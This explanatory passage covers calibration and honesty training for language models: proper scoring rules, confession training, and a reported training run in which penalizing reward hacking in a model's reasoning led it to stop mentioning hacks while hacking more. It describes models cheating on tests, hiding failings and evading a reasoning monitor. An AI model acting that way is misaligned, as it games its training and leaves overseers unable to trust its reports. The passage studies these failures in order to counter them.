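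### Rewards that make the truthful number the best one

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. For this to work, the reward must be highest when the model states its real estimate. Rules for scoring probabilities that have this property, such as the Brier score, are called *proper scoring rules*.

Suppose a model's best estimate of the chance that its answer is right is $p$, and it states $q$. If the answer is right, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$. If it is wrong, the penalty is $q^2$. The expected penalty is therefore

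$$E(q) = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the term $(q-p)^2$ depends on what the model states, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $q = p$. If a model estimates 60 percent, its expected penalty is 0.24 when it states 60 percent and 0.33 when it states 90 percent.

Some sensible-looking penalties encourage a model to misstate its confidence. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, so it is $1-q$ for a right answer and $q$ for a wrong one. If the model estimates its probability of being right as $p$, its expected penalty is $p + q(1-2p)$, which falls as $q$ rises when $p$ is above one half. A model with an estimate of 60 percent would therefore minimize its expected penalty by stating 100 percent.

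A reward for confidence alone can also encourage bad answers. A model could give an answer that it knows is wrong, state 0 percent and avoid any penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine a reward for correctness with the Brier penalty. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

If the model states its real estimate $p$ of the chance that its answer is right, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer with the highest $p$ and states that $p$ as its confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence earns nothing.

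The logarithmic rule, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. But if it replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is lower than the 0 that the deliberately wrong answer would still get.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. Their combined reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of questions that the training did not cover. Miao and Ungar cite similar work in *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains stated confidence with proper scoring rules, and *Rewarding Doubt* (2026), which shapes the reward in reinforcement learning.

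The derivation shows that stating $p$ is the best policy, but training may not reach it. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was trained with such an incentive, and its probabilities above 0.5 were still too high.

The derivation also leaves the source of $p$ unspecified. The reward can't give the model information it lacks. If a cue such as answer consistency predicts correctness in training, the reward will train the model to report that cue.

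Scoring-rule rewards improve accuracy directly, but they improve faithfulness only if the easiest way for the model to get the reward is to use an internal signal about its own answer. When the training questions differ mainly in subject, the model could get much of the reward by learning its success rate for each subject, without using any such signal. Training on questions of mixed difficulty within each subject would make that shortcut less useful.

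### Rewarding an honest confession

Some failures can't be found by checking a model's answer against an answer key. For example, a model may ignore part of an instruction, or pass a coding test with a trick that does not solve the task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to get models to report such failures. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a *confession* after its answer when asked. The confession is an account of whether the model followed the letter and spirit of its instructions.

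The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault did not lower the model's reward. If the two had been combined into a single reward for the overall quality of the response, a model that had cheated could have received a higher reward by hiding it.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the confessions in situations unlike those in training, including ones likely to lead the model to make up facts, ignore instructions or exploit a flaw in how its work was scored. When the model lied or left out its failings in the main answer, it often admitted them in the confession. Training improved this honesty only modestly, so the original model must already have admitted faults fairly often when asked separately.

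The method depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward. But a judge has to decide whether a confession is honest, and a convincing false one might earn just as much. Honesty is more likely to be the easiest option when the misbehavior is blatant and the judge can check the confession against the answer than when the failure is subtle and leaves no evidence.

Confession training targets faithfulness, and it can improve accuracy only when the model detects what went wrong. For example, a model can admit that it skipped a step if it detected the omission. But in the Obama case, an honest confession could just repeat that the answer is correct.

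### What happens when training punishes the admission

Training on a model's reports can also make them less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid part of the penalty either by reward hacking less or by no longer writing about it.

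Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

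These percentages understate the rise in unmentioned hacks, because the total number of hacks probably rose too. If the total also grew by 26 percent, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80.

Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so it was probably the penalty that made the model stop mentioning them in the penalized run, rather than something that happens in any long training run. Dragan and Popa cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

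The experiment concerned written reasoning, but a developer could make the same mistake with stated confidence. If raters prefer assured answers and training rewards what they prefer, a model can get more reward by leaving out its doubts, even if its answers don't improve. Its reports would then reflect those doubts less faithfully, and a monitor that relied on them would find fewer problems while the actual number stayed the same or grew.

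A scoring rule avoids that incentive by rewarding low stated confidence when the answer is wrong. Confession training avoids it by rewarding admissions of fault separately from the work itself. Both still depend on a check that the model can't influence. Graded answers can provide one for accuracy, but checking faithfulness requires a reading of the model's internal state. If developers based the reward on a probe's reading, training could change the hidden states until the reading matched the model's report.
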